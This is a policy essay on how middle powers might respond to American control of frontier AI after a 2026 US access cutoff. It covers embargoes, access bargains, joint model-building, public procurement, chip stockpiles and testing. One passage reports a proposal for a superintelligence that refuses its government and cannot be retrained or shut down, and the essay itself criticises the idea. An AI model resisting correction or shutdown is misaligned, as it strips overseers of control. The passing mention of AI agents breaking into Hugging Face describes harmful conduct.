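The commitment in the second row would cause less diplomatic friction than many governments may assume. If Canada or France promised not to let its companies train models above some size, American developers would lose a small competitor. The limit would hurt Cohere or Mistral, and politicians who had promised voters a national champion.

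Rules for foreign companies are riskier, though the risk depends on how much of a burden they impose. The EU has been questioning American developers about incidents since August without an open trade fight, but answering questions is a small burden. A rule that delayed a release by several months would be a much larger one, and would give a company good reason to ask Washington for help.

An embargo differs from the other commitments because most of the harm is certain. A ban on American AI services would cut off the members' own hospitals and companies. Washington did the same to them for eighteen days in June, but the members would be choosing this cutoff themselves and could not expect it to end as quickly. Retaliation would add to the harm.

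A high activation threshold delays the embargo, but signatories may still face pressure before it takes effect. Washington would know from the text what each signatory intended to do once enough others had joined, and could use the wait to offer members separate deals. Drafters could reduce this risk by leaving the sanctions out of the first text and agreeing on them later, but the great powers would then have less reason to take the first text seriously.

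### Bargaining for access

The Forethought essay appeared before the June order and now reads partly as a warning about it. It predicts that American companies will build superintelligence under American jurisdiction, after which the United States might produce 99% of world GDP. It recommends that middle powers help the United States beat China in return for access to frontier AI on the same terms as American companies.

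The best argument for this plan is that access alone might be enough to keep a country rich. AI creates value when someone combines it with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, their customers may keep most of the gain. The companies also want foreign customers. Forethought therefore suggests that middle powers host American data centres, adopt AI widely and buy large stakes in the companies once they go public. The United States would then lose more if it cut these countries off.

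The bargain is weak because nobody can enforce it. Britain got no exemption, even though it had tested Fable 5 before its release and had long been one of America's closest allies. To address this, Forethought proposes that middle powers be ready to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. But ASML cannot build its machines without American parts, and a country that supplied China's AI industry could hardly expect American troops to stay. Forethought even suggests giving allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks its word, but an American president would be very unlikely to agree to that.

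The last safeguard Forethought proposes is a superintelligence that refuses to help crush other countries. Forethought admits that this would bind the United States only if no American government could retrain the system, switch it off or destroy the data centres it runs on. That conflicts with the Paris declaration, in which developers promised to be able to shut their models down. To protect themselves from the United States, middle powers would be giving up the ability to shut AI down, which is one of the main protections against it.

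In Carnegie's scenarios, Winter-Levy and his colleagues are more cautious about what AI will become. They combine two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, to get four possible worlds: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and the gap between the best American models and the alternatives is large. Nobody can easily copy the systems of a few American companies, partly because those companies have learned to stop rivals from training models on their outputs. US security agencies want to keep the systems from foreigners because they are so useful for hacking and war. A middle power's best protection may then be a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off. If the gap is small, a government that loses American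 models can switch to something nearly as good, so Washington has much less to withhold. Conditions at the time of the June order were closer to this second case than officials may have realised. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does.

The case for holding a chokepoint is strongest in the scenarios where AI threatens middle powers most. A country could also use a chokepoint to back a modest demand, such as restored access to a model. The United States would give up far less by restoring access than by abandoning the race, so a threat to delay equipment deliveries is more believable when the supplier wants only access. But a country without a chokepoint can't acquire one quickly. Carnegie's own example of a successful bet is Taiwan, which began investing in chips in the early 1980s.

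The German Marshall Fund prefers negotiation, through a transatlantic working group where governments would settle disputes over access before they led to orders like the one in June. It argues to Washington that no export controls on frontier AI can work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. This is a reasonable use of those countries' position, though the group would also make them partners in deciding who else is denied access.

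In its earlier work on hedging and alignment, Chatham House thinks aligning with a superpower can be the most rational option for a state with an acute security threat or little technical capacity. But the junior partner then has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change.

### Building something of their own

Other proposals would make middle powers less dependent on American goodwill. The most ambitious, often called the "bridge powers" proposal, would have allied democracies build frontier models jointly. Anton Leicht argues for it in a podcast interview, saying that once frontier AI becomes a core economic input, the countries that own it will keep pulling ahead and all others will remain customers or worse. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

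That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026. If the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia shared it, each would pay about a third of one percent of its GDP. Leicht compares the project to a warplane, which a government buys to have rather than to profit from. He would give the work to a company with wide autonomy and hire leading engineers from existing developers. Each member would appoint one official to deal with the company.

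Money may be a smaller obstacle than American retaliation. Leicht expects the United States to respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing, and limits on Nvidia chips and American coding agents. Members would have to answer by threatening to withhold chip-making supplies. He called similar leverage economically suicidal when campaigners wanted to use it to stop the race. He can reply that a country will take more risks for its own model than for a global cause, which is probably true of its voters. But ASML's American parts would be equally hard to replace in either case.

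A joint developer would also add another competitor, which could make a halt harder to agree on. But middle powers now have almost no frontier training to give up, and a joint project might help restraint by giving them some. They could commit in its founding agreement to stop whenever American and Chinese companies stopped under inspection, though governments that had spent $500 billion might find that promise hard to keep.

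Brookings proposes a more modest goal, "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would have enough capacity and choice that losing one supplier would not leave them at another government's mercy. It advises them to concentrate on AI for factories, robots, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care about both price and who controls the system. Japan, South Korea and Europe have the machines and operating data for this, and American companies are less dominant there. China is strong in robotics, but many governments would not want a Chinese controller in their power grid.

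Its most persuasive point is about public purchasing. EU authorities spend roughly 2 trillion euros a year on goods, works and services. If they committed just 1% of that to AI systems from the coalition, companies could count on orders worth 20 billion euros a year, twice the public money behind the EU's gigafactory programme, and could borrow against those orders. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders from its launch customers and clear responsibility for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American providers.

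The plan is slow and still underfunded. Brookings estimates that it would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. The robotics model from Japan's Noetra project is not due until around 2030. The European Commission's June package on technological sovereignty, which is not yet law, aims for 422 billion euros of investment over a decade, but the financing is undecided. It would apply a strong European standard to only about a tenth of cloud contracts. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

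Brookings' approach fits a restraint agreement better than a joint frontier model does, because a system that controls trains or hospital equipment does not need to be the most capable general model. It could also make restraint easier, since a country that ran its essential services on its own specialised AI would suffer less if it later had to restrict American models.

### Preparing for a crisis

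Some agreements become possible only after something has gone wrong. Chatham House's article on the June order argues that middle powers should build up their cooperation now, partly to prepare for a shared crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash. This cooperation would include monitoring, information exchange, technical shutdown measures and emergency channels between governments. The article accepts that global governance can't start without the United States, and recommends that middle powers work around that with regional arrangements and shared scientific evidence.

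The events of 2026 give this idea some support. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Støre was phoning other leaders by September, and two groups of states had signed texts by November. A worse accident might lead to a stronger text, especially if officials already had a draft and knew whom to call. Preparing is also inexpensive, and nobody in Washington has much reason to punish it.

A crisis can also push governments away from limiting AI. The June order was a small shock about AI safety, and European politicians responded by calling for their own models. After a serious cyberattack, leaders might hoard the best defensive AI instead of agreeing to limit it. They might also be unable to tell which system caused the damage, so its developer's government could easily deny responsibility. And if *The Closing Window* is right that no reliable warning will come before the point of no return,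 a government that waits for a crisis may never get one early enough to help. Preparing for a crisis works better alongside early limits than as a reason to postpone them.

### Can middle powers hold together?

Gideon Rachman, a foreign affairs columnist, doubts the wider effort by middle powers. His Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), published five days after Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will add to their problems.

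Supporters of middle-power cooperation agree that these countries depend on the United States, and treat that as their reason to act. Rachman's point is still a strong objection to the more ambitious plans. A coalition that runs its offices on American software and relies on American weapons would find it very hard to maintain an embargo, and hard to protect a rival AI company. The objection is much weaker against training inspectors or agreeing on what counts as a dangerous model, because members need little from Washington to do either.

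Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, raises a different doubt, arguing from history that these states lack the "ideological glue" to sustain a deeper and more powerful movement. The governments behind the Call, which include Norway, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, do differ in ideology, but they were able to sign a text because they needed to agree on only one subject. That may be enough for shared testing. But sanctions would last for years and hurt some members much more than others, and governments that share little else would have few reasons to accept that.

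### Where restraint and access conflict

A state that asks the United States for guaranteed access to American models is badly placed to threaten a ban on them as a sanction. It also has an interest in the next model being as capable as possible. But an American AI company and its government may want different things. Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in June, the same month that Washington cut off the company's foreign customers. A government could therefore support limits on training and remain on good terms with at least one of its suppliers.

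The conflict is sharper for some measures than for others.

| Measure | Effect on access | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Expert public testers | Companies may share models early | Members get evidence for joint limits |
| Shared stocks of AI chips | A cut-off does less damage | Hidden stocks would weaken a halt, but registered ones need not |
| American data centres at home | The company has more to lose from a cut-off | Inspectors can visit, but the host earns money from the race |
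| Shares in AI companies | The company has a reason to listen | A halt would cost the shareholder money |
| A joint frontier model | Members have a substitute | Another developer joins the race |
| A ban on American AI services | Access ends | Pressure on Washington, at great cost to members |

Testing most clearly serves both aims. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that the UK AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos. They see such access as a source of security and economic growth. An industry employing more than 12,500 people has grown around the institute. The same testing expertise would let a coalition judge whether a model had crossed a threshold.

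But companies can withdraw that access. In September Anthropic left the British institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier, so not every company had shut it out. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 that month, after a long wait, but did not get the newer version. Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan would each be harder to leave out if they agreed to buy only from companies that admit testers from all four. They could justify the rule as a condition of secure access, without mentioning a halt.

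Stockpiling chips can also serve both aims if members do it openly. Brookings recommends that middle powers buy and store advanced chips together, so that no single government can stop their most important systems. A secret stockpile would alarm anyone verifying a limit on training, because its owner could train a large model after everyone else had stopped. To avoid this, members could list every stored chip in the shared register and let one another's inspectors count them. The stockpile would then protect hospitals and power grids if supply were cut off, and the register would already be in use if Washington and Beijing ever wanted one.
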